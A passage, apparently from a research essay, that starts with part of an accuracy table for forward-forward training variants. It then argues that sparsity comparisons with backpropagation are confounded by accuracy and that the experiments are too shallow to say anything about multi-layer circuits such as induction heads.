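| Original forward-forward | 94.0% | 60.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Tang and colleagues' version | 98.4% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 49.9% |

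The accuracy gap between backpropagation and other learning rules is small on digits and large on photographs. If networks that differ in accuracy also differ in sparsity, the cause could be how well they have learned the task rather than how their learning rules assign credit. This is plausible because transformers trained on random data became sparse without learning anything useful. A fairer test would compare networks with the same architecture, data and objective at equal accuracy.

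The experiments are also small and shallow, which further limits the conclusions. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) extends the method to convolutional networks, but only for image classification. Olshausen and Field's network has one layer of learned patterns, and the kernel machines have no hidden layers. None of these experiments tests whether a local rule could form an induction head, which depends on another head in an earlier layer. They are stronger evidence about edge detectors, sparse codes and modular arithmetic than about circuits that span several layers.
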